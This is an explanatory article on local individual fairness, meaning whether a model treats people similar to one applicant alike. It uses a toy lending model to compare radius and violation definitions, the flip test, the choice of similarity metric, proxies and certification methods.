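# Local individual fairness: measuring whether a model treats similar people alike at a single input

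## What local individual fairness means

A machine-learning model has local individual fairness at a single input (one person's data) if it would give the same output, or nearly the same, to everyone sufficiently similar to that person. For example, if a bank's model refuses someone a loan, local individual fairness concerns whether the model would have approved a similar person. The model's overall accuracy and its approval rates for men and women are separate matters.

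Researchers divide definitions of fairness into group and individual definitions. Group definitions compare statistics, such as approval rates, between sets of people. Individual definitions compare how a model treats one person with how it treats similar people, and the local version makes this comparison for only one person. Individual definitions have been used less in practice. Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, attribute this to the difficulty of specifying what makes two people similar.

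### A lending model with three features

A model is a function that takes an input x, a list of numbers describing one person, and returns an output. The output can be a score, a number on a continuous scale, or a label, one of a few categories such as "approve" and "refuse". The label often comes from comparing the score with a cut-off. A sensitive attribute is a feature, such as sex or race, that should not change the output.

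A toy lender is enough to show how the definitions work:

score = 0.6a + 0.8h − 0.3s, and the model approves if the score is at least 0.

Here a is income and h is credit history, both standardised so that 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. The sensitive attribute s is either 0 or 1. The term −0.3s stands for an effect that a neural network might learn from past decisions and spread over thousands of weights, where nobody can read it off. Few real lenders would write such a term into a formula.

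The refused applicant has a = 0.2, h = 0.1 and s = 1. Her score is 0.12 + 0.08 − 0.30 = −0.10, just under the cut-off.

The definition also needs a distance d(x, x′), which measures how different two people are for the purpose of this decision. For the toy lender, we use the straight-line distance in a and h and leave out s. Two applicants with the same income and credit history are then at distance 0, even if one has s = 0 and the other has s = 1. Somebody has to choose this distance by making a judgement about people, because it can't be derived from the mathematics.

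### Similar treatment as an inequality

Local individual fairness is based on a principle from Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011). *Fairness Through Awareness* proposes that a classifier should treat two people similarly if they are similar with respect to the task. Credit was one of the paper's motivating cases. The Wall Street Journal had reported in 2010 that an online tracking company sorted web visitors into 66 market segments, and that Capital One used the segment to decide which credit card to show each visitor.

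They turned the principle into a Lipschitz condition, the mathematician's term for a limit on how fast a function may change:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y) for every pair of people x and y.

M is the classifier, and M(x) is a probability distribution over the possible decisions about x, for example a 70% chance of approval and a 30% chance of refusal. D, on the left, is the distance between the two people's distributions, and d(x, y), on the right, is the distance between the people themselves. So the difference in treatment must not exceed the difference between the people.

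The first candidate for D is statistical distance, which is half the sum, over all outcomes, of the absolute differences between x's and y's probabilities. With only two outcomes, this is the difference in their chances of approval. If x has a 70% chance and y has 55%, then D is 0.15, and the pair satisfies the condition only if d(x, y) is at least 0.15.

Statistical distance never exceeds 1, so whoever sets d has to scale it to put very different people at a distance close to 1. Dwork and colleagues also consider a D built on ratios of probabilities, which has no upper limit. The two measures can rank pairs differently. Chances of 10% and 5% are as far apart in statistical distance as chances of 55% and 50%, but by the ratio measure (the natural logarithm of the largest ratio across outcomes) the first pair is 0.69 apart and the second only 0.11.

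A lender can satisfy the condition under any d by giving everybody the same 50% chance, but this is useless. Dwork and colleagues therefore treat the inequality as a constraint. The lender minimises its expected losses, however it defines them, among the classifiers that satisfy the condition for every pair.

The condition compares chances of approval because a fixed yes-or-no rule has to switch from no to yes at some point, and two people on either side of that point get outcomes at distance 1, the maximum, however alike they are. For example, suppose two applicants to the toy lender both have a = 0 and s = 0, but one has h = 0 and the other has h = −0.01. The first scores 0 and gets the loan, while the second scores −0.008 and does not. They are 0.01 apart, so the condition allows their chances of approval to differ by at most 0.01, but the actual difference is 1.

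Wu, Chen and Liu (2022) proved a general version of this in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization*. If a deterministic rule accepts some people and rejects others, and the space of inputs has no gaps, then some close pair breaks the condition. Multiplying the permitted difference by a constant, however large, does not prevent this.

A lender can smooth out the step with a lottery, letting the chance of approval rise gradually with the score, drawing one random cut-off between 0 and 1, and approving everyone whose chance reaches it. Wu and colleagues show that this procedure preserves the fairness of the underlying chances on average over the draw. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) shows that when people alter their features to win a better decision, a fixed threshold cannot satisfy individual fairness in some cases, while a randomised one can under suitable conditions.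 If the lender instead makes a fresh draw for every application, the same person can apply twice with identical data and get different answers, which Wu and colleagues reasonably count as a kind of unfairness too. A single draw for everyone avoids this inconsistency, but once the cut-off is drawn, people just above and just below it still get different decisions.

### Two definitions at one input

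The local definitions keep the fixed rule and loosen the requirement. They hold one person, x, constant and vary only the other, x′. They also replace the Lipschitz condition, under which closer people must get closer outcomes, with a threshold. Within distance r of x, the output may change by no more than a set amount. *Verifying Individual Fairness in Machine Learning Models* (John, Vijaykeerthy and Saha, 2020) applies this threshold to all pairs of inputs, and later papers narrowed it to pairs that include one chosen input. A lender with a sharp cut-off can now pass at most inputs and fail only at those close to the cut-off.

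The radius form deals with labels. A model f is fair at x up to distance r if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ r.

Here f(x) is the label that x receives, and x′ ranges over every possible input, including people who aren't in any dataset. The fairness radius r* is the largest distance within which the label never changes, so a larger radius is better. *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) uses this form in a system that gives each customer a certificate for her own case. It uses the same distance as the toy lender above, which is the straight-line distance over the ordinary features, with a weight of 0 on the sensitive ones.

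A second applicant has a = −0.5, h = −0.5 and s = 1, which gives a score of −1.0, a clear refusal. A person with average income, average credit history and s = 0 is about 0.71 away from him, scores exactly 0 and gets the loan. The applicant's fairness radius must therefore be smaller than 0.71. One approved neighbour is enough to set this upper limit, but checking refused neighbours one by one can't establish the radius, because the next one might be approved. Establishing it requires a proof that covers every neighbour within the radius at once, called a certificate.

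The violation form deals with numerical outputs, such as the score or the probability of approval. The user fixes r beforehand and looks for the largest change:

v = the maximum of |f(x′) − f(x)| over every x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ r.

Here f(x) is a number, and the vertical bars mean the size of the difference, ignoring its sign. Wicker, Piratla and Weller (2023), in *Certification of Distributional Individual Fairness*, call v the violation. At v = 0 the model is perfectly fair at x for that r, and a larger v is worse.

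For the second applicant, we set r = 0.5. A person with a = −0.2, h = −0.1 and s = 0 is exactly 0.5 away from him and scores −0.20, which is 0.8 higher than his −1.0, so v is at least 0.8. The model refuses this person too, so comparing only labels would miss the difference in scores.

An upper bound on the violation can give a lower bound on the radius. The second applicant's score is 1.0 below the cut-off. If v stays under 1.0 for some r, nobody within r of him can reach approval, so his radius is at least r. A lower bound on the radius doesn't limit the violation, because the score can change a lot without crossing the cut-off.

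The definition depends on the kind of model. John and colleagues require a classifier to give similar people the same label. For regression models, which predict a quantity such as an interest rate, they require the predictions for similar people to differ by a sufficiently small amount.

The papers use the same Greek letters for different things. John and colleagues write ε for the distance between people and δ for the change in output. So do Benussi, Patane and colleagues (2022), in *Individual Fairness Guarantees for Neural Networks*, and Yadav and colleagues also use ε for the distance. Wicker and colleagues (2023) use δ for the distance and ε for the change, even though Wicker also co-wrote the 2022 paper. A larger ε therefore means a stronger guarantee in the first notation and a weaker one in the second. Here r is always the distance between people and v the change in output.

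The word "local" is also used in different ways. Dwork and colleagues call their approach local, although their inequality covers every pair of people. Zhao and Ng (2026), in *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency*, study a score that compares a person's prediction with an average of the predictions for nearby people in a dataset, giving closer people more weight.

The inconsistency score is a related but weaker measure. Suppose a person has two equally close neighbours, one with a prediction 0.3 above hers and one 0.3 below. If only those two count, their average matches her prediction and her inconsistency score is 0. The violation over a region that contains them is at least 0.3. Zhao and Ng acknowledge this cancellation, and intend their measure as a less restrictive way to find people whose predictions look out of line. The score also depends on who else is in the dataset,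 and a person with no close neighbours there gets a 0. The radius depends only on the model, the person and the distance, and the violation depends only on those and the chosen r.

### The flip test

The simplest check of this kind is to change only the sensitive attribute s and see whether the output changes. This is the radius form at r = 0 when the distance ignores s, because anyone at distance 0 from an applicant has the same income and credit history and can differ only in s.

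The first applicant fails the test. With s = 1 her score is −0.10 and the model refuses her; with s = 0 and everything else the same, her score is 0.20 and the model approves her. Since the label already changes at distance 0, she has no positive fairness radius. Changing s moves the second applicant's score from −1.0 to −0.7, but the model refuses him either way, so he passes. The sensitive attribute lowers both applicants' scores by 0.3, but it changes the decision only for the first.

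John and colleagues give each feature, or set of features, its own threshold for how much it may vary. Their scheme becomes the same flip test when the sensitive attribute has no limit and all other thresholds are zero. In *Correct-By-Construction*, Zhang and Sun (2025) state the test for attributes with more than two values, requiring the label to stay the same for every alternative value of s. They class this as one type of local individual fairness, alongside versions that cover a region around the input.

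Software engineers were using the idea before most of the work on certificates. *Fairness Testing* (2017) introduced Themis, a tool that measures discrimination by running software on an input, such as a defendant's record, then changing one characteristic, such as race, and checking whether the output changes. The evaluation covered 20 pieces of software, 12 of which were designed to be fair, and showed that developers can easily introduce discrimination even when they are trying to avoid it.

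*Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) compares the strict and the relaxed neighbourhood. Only sensitive attributes differ in the strict one, while the relaxed one also lets each ordinary feature change by up to its own small limit. The paper's example is a tiny network with a sensitive feature that runs from 0 to 8 and an ordinary feature that may change by up to 1. The network outputs 0.2 at the input (4, 0), which counts as a yes, and −0.6 at (8, 1), which counts as a no, so it violates individual fairness at (4, 0). By the same arithmetic, it also outputs −0.6 at (8, 0), so the flip test alone would have caught the violation.

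Ma and colleagues count x′ as a relevant neighbour of x only if the two differ in at least one sensitive attribute, whereas Yadav and colleagues also count neighbours that share all of x's sensitive attributes.

Take a refused applicant with s = 0, a = 0 and h = −0.1, whose score is −0.08. A person with the same s and income but h = 0, at distance 0.1, gets the loan. Under Yadav and colleagues' definition, that neighbour limits the radius. Under the other definition, the neighbour is irrelevant because s is the same, and nobody with s = 1 within that distance gets approved. Two papers can therefore report different results for the same person and model, depending on whether they count every nearby change in the label or only those that come with a change in the sensitive attribute.

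*FlipTest* (Black, Yeom and Fredrikson, 2019) differs from the flip test despite the similar name. It matches each woman in the data with a male counterpart and compares the model's decisions for the two, instead of flipping the attribute. The matching uses optimal transport, a method that pairs off two populations so that the total distance between partners is as small as possible.

Their reason is that a model can discriminate through features that correlate with the sensitive one. In their illustration, a hiring model uses only hair length and work experience, so it has no gender input to flip. The toy lender could also discriminate this way if people with s = 1 tend to have weaker credit histories because banks turned them away in the past. The flip test would miss this because it holds h fixed. Black and colleagues treat a difference between partners in their own method as a reason to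 investigate further, since it may have a legitimate explanation.

### What group metrics and global guarantees require instead

A group metric compares populations, so it cannot be computed for the refused applicant alone. Demographic parity, the best-known group metric, requires equal rates of favourable outcomes across groups. Benítez-Peña and colleagues write it as P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 0) − P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 1) ≈ 0, where Ŷ = 1 means a favourable decision, S is the group, and each P is the share of that group who receive the decision. Calculating this difference for the toy lender requires the incomes and credit histories of the applicants in each group as well as the lender's formula, because the rates depend on who applies.

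A global guarantee applies the local requirement to every pair of similar inputs that the model could receive. For classifiers, *CertiFair* (Khedr and Shoukry, 2022) defines it as giving the same class to any two similar inputs in the input domain. A model that meets the requirement globally also meets it at any single input, as Zhang and Sun point out, but meeting it at one input does not imply meeting it globally. The global version also covers applicants the model will never see, such as Wicker and colleagues' example of a three-year-old billionaire who wants a small-business loan. Distributional individual fairness falls between local and global guarantees. It bounds the average local violation over the observed population and all populations close to it. Yurochkin and colleagues first proposed it in 2019, and Wicker and colleagues produced the first formal certificates for it.

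## Choosing who counts as similar

Testing local individual fairness starts with a similarity metric, the distance d used in all the definitions above. The metric determines whom the tester compares with the applicant, so a model can pass at an input under one metric and fail under another. Dwork and colleagues called justifying the metric one of the most challenging parts of their framework. Fifteen years later, *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026) describes the choice as "hardly trivial" because it requires deep knowledge of the specific application.

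### Weights, units and limits

The simplest option is a weighted distance, which Benussi and colleagues write as

d(x, x′) = (θ₁|x₁ − x₁′|ᵖ + … + θₙ|xₙ − xₙ′|ᵖ)^(1/p).

Each θ is the weight of one feature, and p = 2 with equal weights gives the ordinary straight-line distance. The sensitive attribute gets a weight of 0, as in the toy lender's distance. Lowering the weight of an ordinary feature makes more people count as similar, so the test becomes stricter. Benussi and colleagues suggest setting the ordinary weights according to how strongly each feature correlates with the sensitive attribute. Anyone can read a list of weights and dispute it, which is an advantage over the more elaborate options below.

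However, the formula adds up quantities in different units, so changing the unit of one feature can change who counts as most similar. Suppose an applicant earns 30,000 a year and has 5 years of credit history. Anna earns 30,200 and has 15 years of history, while Ben earns 32,000 and has 5. With income in single units, Anna is about 200 away from the applicant and Ben is 2,000 away, so Anna is the nearest neighbour. With income in thousands, Anna is about 10 away and Ben is 2 away, so Ben is the nearest neighbour.

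Standardising the features removes the dependence on units. If one standard deviation is 10,000 for income and 5 years for credit history, Anna's distance is 2.0 and Ben's is 0.2. But the distances then depend on who else is in the data. A few very rich applicants could raise the standard deviation of income to 40,000, which would reduce Ben's distance to 0.05. A lender that standardises should therefore fix the standard deviations along with the weights.

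John and colleagues set a separate limit on each gap |xᵢ − xᵢ′| rather than adding features together. A lender could count two people as similar if their incomes differ by at most 2,000, their credit histories differ by at most one year, and they have the same occupation, regardless of sex. Measuring income in thousands changes the limit from 2,000 to 2 but leaves the set of similar people unchanged.

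In *Learning Certified Individually Fair Representations*, Ruoss, Balunović and colleagues (2020) express the same kind of rule in logical form. In their example, two people are similar if they match on every categorical feature except race and each numerical feature differs by no more than a fixed amount. In their framework, a data regulator writes the rule, and separate companies process the data and train the classifier.

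Separate limits on each feature can count people as similar who are far apart overall, because a neighbour can reach every limit at once. With 16 features, the most distant neighbour is four times as far away in a straight line as someone who differs on only one feature, by the full limit. The toy lender's second applicant is 0.5 below average on both features, which puts him about 0.71 from the approved person with average values. Limits of 0.5 on each feature make the two people neighbours, but a straight-line limit of r = 0.5 does not.

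### Correlated features and learned representations

The Mahalanobis distance takes account of how features vary together:

d(x, x′) = √((x − x′)ᵀ S (x − x′)).

S is a square table of numbers, chosen so that the quantity under the root is never negative. For the toy lender's two ordinary features, with gaps Δa and Δh between two people, the formula becomes

d² = S₁₁Δa² + 2S₁₂ΔaΔh + S₂₂Δh².

S₁₁ and S₂₂ are ordinary weights, but the weighted distance has no equivalent of S₁₂. In the classical version, S is the inverse of the features' covariance matrix. Suppose income and credit history have a correlation of 0.8. Someone who is 0.5 higher on both is then 0.53 away, while someone who is 0.5 higher on income and 0.5 lower on history is 1.58 away. The first distance is smaller because people who earn more usually have better histories too. The straight-line distance is 0.71 in both cases.

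Whether an unusual combination should count as a large difference depends on the decision being made and can't be determined from a correlation. The correlation may also come from past discrimination. For 20 features, S has 210 separate entries, so in practice someone has to estimate it from data.

Another option is to measure distance in a learned representation, d(φ(x), φ(x′)), where φ is usually a neural network that turns each input into a new list of numbers. This suits text and images, where the raw features mean little by themselves. For example, two CVs can describe the same career without sharing a sentence. Benussi and colleagues note that this flexibility makes the metric harder to interpret, and an applicant can hardly dispute a distance that nobody can explain to her. Ruoss and colleagues instead start from the regulator's written rule and train the network to place people the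 rule counts as similar close together, so the definition of similarity stays readable.

### Learning the metric from people's judgements

People may recognise similar cases without being able to write a formula for similarity. *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (Ilvento, 2019) builds a metric from the answers of an arbiter, a fair-minded person who knows the field. The arbiter would find it hard to give consistent numerical distances, so most of the questions take the form "is a closer to b or to c?"

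The method picks one person as a representative and uses these easy questions to sort everyone else by distance from that person. The arbiter then supplies a few numerical distances to label the sorted list. For N people, the number of easy questions grows roughly as N log N, while the number of hard ones grows only as the larger of log N and 1/α, where α is the error the user will accept.

The estimated distance between x and y is the difference between their distances from the representative. If x is 0.3 from the representative and y is 0.5, the estimate is 0.2, but the true distance could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8. Ilvento accepts such underestimates because a model that satisfies the fairness condition with distances that are too short also satisfies it with the true ones. In a local test, an underestimate can bring extra people inside r. A pass is still trustworthy, up to the error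 α, but a failure may come from someone who isn't similar. Adding representatives and keeping the largest estimate for each pair reduces the underestimation.

Ilvento's main results assume that the arbiter has no explicit biases, answers consistently and never changes her mind, and that different arbiters would agree. A relaxed version allows bounded errors in the numbers she gives and lets her say that a comparison is too close to decide.

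Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, drop the numerical questions and allow for mistakes in the arbiter's answers. In their model, if b and c are equally far from a, she is equally likely to pick either. If c's squared distance from a is 1 greater than b's, she picks b 73% of the time. The algorithm looks for the Mahalanobis matrix that makes the observed answers most likely. For classifiers trained with the learned metric, fairness under the learned and true metrics differed by less than 1% on the paper's measure.

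However, the researchers simulated all the answers instead of asking people, using the same model that the algorithm assumes. They sampled half of all possible comparisons. For the synthetic datasets of 120 people, that comes to about 840,000 answers, far more than a panel of credit officers would give.

*Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data* (Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues, 2020) offers two methods that also learn a Mahalanobis matrix. FACE starts from groups of examples that deserve the same treatment, such as people's first names in a program that screens CVs. Since differences within such a group ought to be irrelevant, FACE finds the main directions in which the group varies and gives them zero weight. EXPLORE starts from pairs that a person has marked as comparable or not. It fits the matrix to these answers by modelling the probability that a pair is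 marked "comparable" as 2/(1 + eᵈ), where d is here the squared distance. This probability is 100% at d = 0, 54% at d = 1 and 9% at d = 3.

FACE makes better use of clean data. But if the people in a group also differ in ways that matter for the decision, FACE discards some of those differences, and EXPLORE handles such noise better. Each method used 1,200 popular baby names from New York to remove five of seven unfair associations from a set of word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent words). Neither removed the association between male or female terms and mathematics or the arts.

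In a test on census data, Mukherjee and colleagues generated the comparisons with a rule that counted two people as comparable if they had opposite genders and fell in the same income bracket. A classifier trained with the resulting metric gave consistent predictions across changes of race and gender 98.7% of the time, compared with 86.5% for an ordinary classifier, but its balanced accuracy was 79.4% rather than 82.9%. Because the rule uses actual incomes to decide who is comparable, the metric will reflect any discrimination that has lowered some people's incomes.

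*An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data* (2019) describes a similarity metric learned from people's ratings of individual criminal defendants. People find it easier to compare individuals than to rate each one separately, but past decisions have already produced many separate judgements, so using existing records could reduce the need to collect new ones.

Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues (2025) compared such a metric with people's judgments in *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation*. They showed 234 participants 14 pairs of real defendants from Maryland. A similarity function based on criminal history rated the two people in each pair as highly similar, but a model had labelled one low-risk and the other high-risk. Participants who saw only the criminal history called the different labels fair in 54.0% of their ratings. The rate was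 55.9% when the description included race, 54.2% with sex and 58.5% with age, and none of these differences was statistically significant.

Nguyen and colleagues nevertheless recommend that the similarity function include age and sex and ignore race. The ratings alone can't support that, and the case for age rests on participants' written explanations and on US law. It may matter more that in 54.0% of ratings, participants accepted opposite labels for people the function treated as similar. Either the function left out something participants considered relevant, or they deferred to the model.

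### Proxies and counterfactual fairness

A proxy is a feature that carries information about the sensitive attribute. Suppose the toy lender drops s and uses p instead, where p = 1 for a postcode district in which 90% of residents belong to one racial group:

score = 0.6a + 0.8h − 0.3p.

The first applicant, with a = 0.2 and h = 0.1, lives in that district and scores −0.10, so she is refused. Changing her race in the records has no effect, so she passes the flip test. If the metric puts zero weight on race and an ordinary weight on postcode, everyone outside the district is at least 1 away from her, so the violation at r = 0 is 0. Yet a person in another district with the same income and credit history scores 0.20 and gets the loan. If the metric also puts zero weight on postcode, that person is at distance 0 from her and the violation is 0.3.

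Dwork and colleagues call this redundant encoding. Their examples include redlining, in which banks deny services to whole neighbourhoods because the residents are poor or people of colour. They also cite an informal study that used the sexual preferences of a man's male friends to predict whether he was interested in men, so deleting his own preference from his profile would hide little.

Many proxies are also relevant to the decision, so giving every proxy a weight of 0 rules out useful information. For example, a home insurer could not use postcode even where it helps predict flood risk. In their census test, Mukherjee and colleagues instead fitted a model that predicts gender and removed from the metric only the combination of features that this model used. Two people who differ only along that combination are then at distance 0, but other differences in the same features still count.

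Counterfactual fairness uses causal relations to address this problem. In *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017), Kusner, Loftus and colleagues call a decision fair to a person if it would be the same in a world where she belonged to a different demographic group and everything her group membership caused was different too. *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2022) contrasts this with similarity-based definitions, which use associations between features.

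A third applicant to the original toy lender has a = −0.2, h = −0.2 and s = 1, and scores −0.58. Flipping s alone raises his score to −0.28, which the lender would still refuse, so he passes the flip test. But if banks' past treatment of people with s = 1 lowered their credit histories by 0.4, then with s = 0 he would have had h = 0.2 and a score of 0.04. The lender would have approved him, so the decision is counterfactually unfair.

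That verdict depends on the 0.4. If past treatment lowered his credit history by only 0.3, his counterfactual score is −0.04 and the decision counts as fair. Nobody can observe the size of this effect directly, because nobody can observe the same man with a different history. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) makes the related criticism that, before applying the definition, someone must choose which counterfactual worlds to consider and what makes one close to the actual world.

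Some researchers combine the two approaches. *Causal Adversarial Perturbations for Individual Fairness and Robustness in Heterogeneous Data Spaces* (2023) derives the distance from a causal model, and *Causal Fair Metric* (2023) adds a way to learn such a metric from data. The term "counterfactual" can mislead here because some authors also use it for the flip test, as Benítez-Peña and colleagues show.

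### Impossible neighbours and the choice of r

A search for similar people covers every combination of numbers within r, including combinations that no person could have. John and colleagues give each feature a permitted range and restrict some features to whole numbers, but they sometimes let a feature such as age take fractional values because whole numbers slow the search. A model that passes the check on this larger set also passes it for real people, but a failure may come from an invalid neighbour. The program then has to reject that neighbour and keep searching, possibly without end.

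Ranges for single features don't exclude impossible combinations, such as a 19-year-old with 15 years of credit history, so the tester has to add a rule for each one. Features computed from others also need rules. For example, if income changes, the ratio of debt to income must change with it.

Categorical features cause a different problem, because numbering the categories creates arbitrary distances. If a lender codes employed as 1, self-employed as 2 and unemployed as 3, an employed person is twice as far from an unemployed person as from a self-employed one. The usual remedy, one-hot encoding, gives each category its own feature with the value 0 or 1. Any two people with different employment statuses are then at least 1.41 apart in unweighted Euclidean distance, so a test with r = 0.5 never compares them, whether or not anyone intended that.

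The radius r has no natural value, and it doesn't carry over from one model to another. For a model with one standardised feature, r = 0.5 allows a difference of half a standard deviation. With 16 features, a neighbour who differs equally on all of them can differ by only 0.125 standard deviations on each. One sensible way to set r is to collect pairs of people whom experts agree are similar and choose a distance that covers most of them. Benussi and colleagues point out that the threshold definition requires an analysis across several values of r, since a result at one value may not hold at another.

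### The moral judgement inside the metric

All these options require someone to decide which differences between people can legitimately affect the decision. Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, argues that this makes individual fairness circular as a definition of fairness.

Fleisher compares two universities. One trains an admissions system on past decisions that favoured white applicants. The system predicts success accurately, because racism on campus and in the job market holds black students back. The other university adds points to black applicants' test scores to make up for possible bias in the test and poorer access to preparation. For each system, we can define a metric under which it treats similar people similarly. The principle of similar treatment therefore can't distinguish the two systems without a prior judgement about the fair use of race.

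Choosing who counts as similar is still difficult when the metric is learned from people. A large enough panel of arbiters averages out random mistakes, but Fleisher points out that it doesn't average out a bias most of the panel shares. Olson and colleagues' model allows for only random errors.

Fleisher also doubts that a metric exists for every task. Suppose an admissions committee can't choose between Bridget, who volunteers for a charity, and Claire, who wins science competitions. Claire then retakes a test and gains 20 points, and the committee still can't choose. If indecision means the two are equally far from an ideal applicant, then Claire is as far from the ideal as Bridget both before and after the retake. But the retake also brought Claire closer to the ideal, and no metric can satisfy both conditions.

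This argument applies to metrics that have to rank people by a single number. A yes-or-no rule for similarity, like the one Ruoss and colleagues use, avoids the problem because it doesn't rank anybody. But the committee would still have to decide whether charity work and science prizes make two applicants similar, so the circularity remains.

Dwork and colleagues accepted that the similarity metric must come from outside the mathematics. They assume that it is public and open to discussion and continual refinement, and they expect a regulator to impose it or a civil rights organisation to propose it. Where the truth about similarity is unavailable, they would use society's best current approximation. They say that lenders and universities already rely on metrics, such as credit scores, and should make them public.

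Fleisher's objection succeeds against individual fairness as a definition, and publicity doesn't answer it. But a test doesn't need a definition of fairness if it has a stated standard, and Fleisher allows that a metric may be a useful way to aggregate moral judgements people have already made. The practical weakness of this reply is that, for now, the organisation running the test usually has to choose the metric itself. In 2020, Mukherjee and colleagues knew of no widely accepted metric for most tasks, and in 2025, Nguyen and colleagues reported that no US statute or regulation had put individual fairness into operational form.

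### Settling the metric before the test

A lender that chooses its metric after seeing the results can pick one that its model passes. The second applicant, with a score of −1.0, shows how easy this would be:

| Who counts as similar (any value of s) | Highest score among them | Is anyone approved? |
|---|---|---|
| Same income and credit history | −0.70 | No |
| Straight-line distance up to 0.5 | −0.20 | No |
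| Mahalanobis distance up to 0.5, correlation 0.8 | −0.04 | No |
| Each feature within 0.5 | 0.00 | Yes |
| Distance up to 0.5, with weights of 1 on income and 0.25 on credit history | 0.15 | Yes |

The tester should write the metric down before running the model. The record should include the features and their units, the weights or limits, how each likely proxy is treated, the rules that exclude impossible people, the value of r and the reason for it, and who approved these choices. Approval by a regulator or by representatives of the people affected carries more weight than approval by the team that built the model.

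The tester should then repeat the test under a few alternative definitions of similarity, also fixed in advance. The choice of definition matters more in some cases than in others. *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* (2025) compared several distance metrics in two simulated settings. Measured fairness differed little between metrics in hiring, but one metric gave a clearly different result in fraud detection.

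When the alternatives disagree, the tester should report all the results and identify the neighbour that causes the disagreement. In the table's fourth row, that neighbour has average income, average credit history and s = 0. Whoever approved the metric can then decide whether this person is similar enough to the applicant to deserve the same answer.

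## Measuring a model at one input

Once the tester has fixed the metric, it makes sense to start with a flip test, then search for a counterexample (a similar person who gets a different output), and then compute a certificate. The flip test takes a few runs and may be enough to show that the model treats similar people differently. A search takes more runs, and failing to find a counterexample doesn't prove that none exists. A certificate proves that there are no counterexamples, but computing one normally requires the model's weights.

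A counterexample gives an upper bound on the fairness radius, and a certificate gives a lower bound. If the bounds are too far apart to be useful, the tester needs a better search for counterexamples or a tighter certificate.

### The flip test on three applicants

Applicant B is the woman the toy lender refused with a score of −0.10, and applicant C is the man with a score of −1.0. Applicant A is new and has above-average income and credit history.

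| Applicant | Score with s = 0 | Score with s = 1 | Flip test | Fairness radius r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (a = 0.5, h = 0.5) | 0.7, approved | 0.4, approved | Passes | 0.4 |
| B (a = 0.2, h = 0.1) | 0.2, approved | −0.1, refused | Fails | None |
| C (a = −0.5, h = −0.5) | −0.7, refused | −1.0, refused | Passes | 0.7 |

The radii follow from the formula because √(0.6² + 0.8²) = 1, so moving a distance t in income and credit history changes the score by at most t. A is closest to refusal when s = 1. The score is then 0.4 above the cut-off, so nobody less than 0.4 away can be refused. The nearest point on the cut-off has a = 0.26, h = 0.18 and s = 1. C is closest to approval when s = 0. The score is then 0.7 below the cut-off, and the nearest person who gets a loan has a = −0.08, h = 0.06 and s = 0. The lender approves a score of exactly 0, so A's label still holds at a distance of exactly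 0.4, but C's does not hold at exactly 0.7. Neither radius depends on the applicant's own value of s, because the metric does not include s.

For B, the failed flip test settles any question about labels, so the tester can stop there.

The violation v is the same for applicants A, B and C. Flipping s changes any score by 0.3, and a move of r in the other two features can add as much as r, so v = 0.3 + r for everyone. At r = 0.1, v is 0.40.

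The flip test requires only the model's answers and permission to submit altered applications. With several sensitive attributes, the tester has to try every combination, so a lender that records two sexes and five racial categories needs ten runs per applicant. A failure proves that the model treats similar people differently under any metric that gives the sensitive attributes zero weight, but a pass shows only that it treats people at distance 0 from the applicant alike.

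### Searching for a counterexample

*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a fairness audit as an optimisation problem in which the auditor looks for the "witness" that most strongly violates the criterion. In a test at one input, the witness is a person within r of the applicant.

The simplest search picks neighbours at random. Suppose the tester sets r = 0.5 for applicant A and picks uniformly from the neighbours with s = 1. The lender refuses about 5% of these neighbours, so 100 picks will almost certainly include a refusal. At r = 0.41, it refuses only about 0.23%, so about 80% of searches of 100 picks would find no refusals, even though the model isn't fair at A up to 0.41.

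Extra features make this much worse. If a model has 20 ordinary features and its cut-off is again a flat surface 0.4 from the applicant, the share of neighbours beyond the cut-off at r = 0.5 falls from 5% to about two in a million.

A gradient search is more efficient. The gradient measures how the output responds to a small change in each feature. The tester steps in the direction that moves the output fastest towards the other label, pulls the point back if it leaves the permitted region, and repeats. For A, she sets s = 1 and moves 0.41 against the gradient. The score drops from 0.4 to −0.01, so one step finds a refused neighbour. This search needs access to the gradients or enough queries to estimate them.

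Gradient searches can get stuck, however. The tiny network that Ma and colleagues use as an example computes

y = 1 − 0.1 × ReLU(x₁ + 6x₂) − 0.1 × ReLU(x₁ − 6x₂),

where x₁ is the sensitive feature, x₂ is the ordinary one, and the answer is yes if y is at least 0. ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Suppose the search holds x₁ at 4 and starts from x₂ = 0. A small change in x₂ raises one ReLU term by as much as it lowers the other, so y stays at 0.2 and the gradient is zero. The search has no direction to follow and stays where it is, although the answer becomes no as soon as x₂ passes 1. Starting from several random points would probably solve the problem here, but no number of starting points guarantees success in general.

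The same technique works for the violation. Wicker and colleagues use a gradient search to find a large change in the output, which gives a lower bound on v.

Some testing tools search the whole input space for discriminatory inputs. Aequitas, for example, first samples widely and then makes small changes around promising inputs. A tester who starts with one applicant needs only the second stage. If she finds no discrimination, she should report how many neighbours she tried and how she chose them, rather than call the model fair at that input.

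### Turning the fairness question into a robustness question

Queries alone can't certify an arbitrary model, because its output could change between any two tested points. Certification methods usually use the model's weights, which determine the output between those points.

*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Online Fairness* (Rathi, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, 2026) measures fairness without using the model's weights, by comparing the decisions for every pair of actual clients within a set distance of each other. This detects inconsistencies among people who applied, but not between an applicant and a similar person who never applied.

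FairProof, the system by Yadav and colleagues, does use the model's weights. Its certification algorithm relies on a connection between fairness and robustness. A model is robust at an input up to distance r if no change of size r or less alters its label. The fairness radius is defined in almost the same way, except that robustness normally counts changes in every feature toward the distance, while the fairness metric ignores changes in the sensitive attribute.

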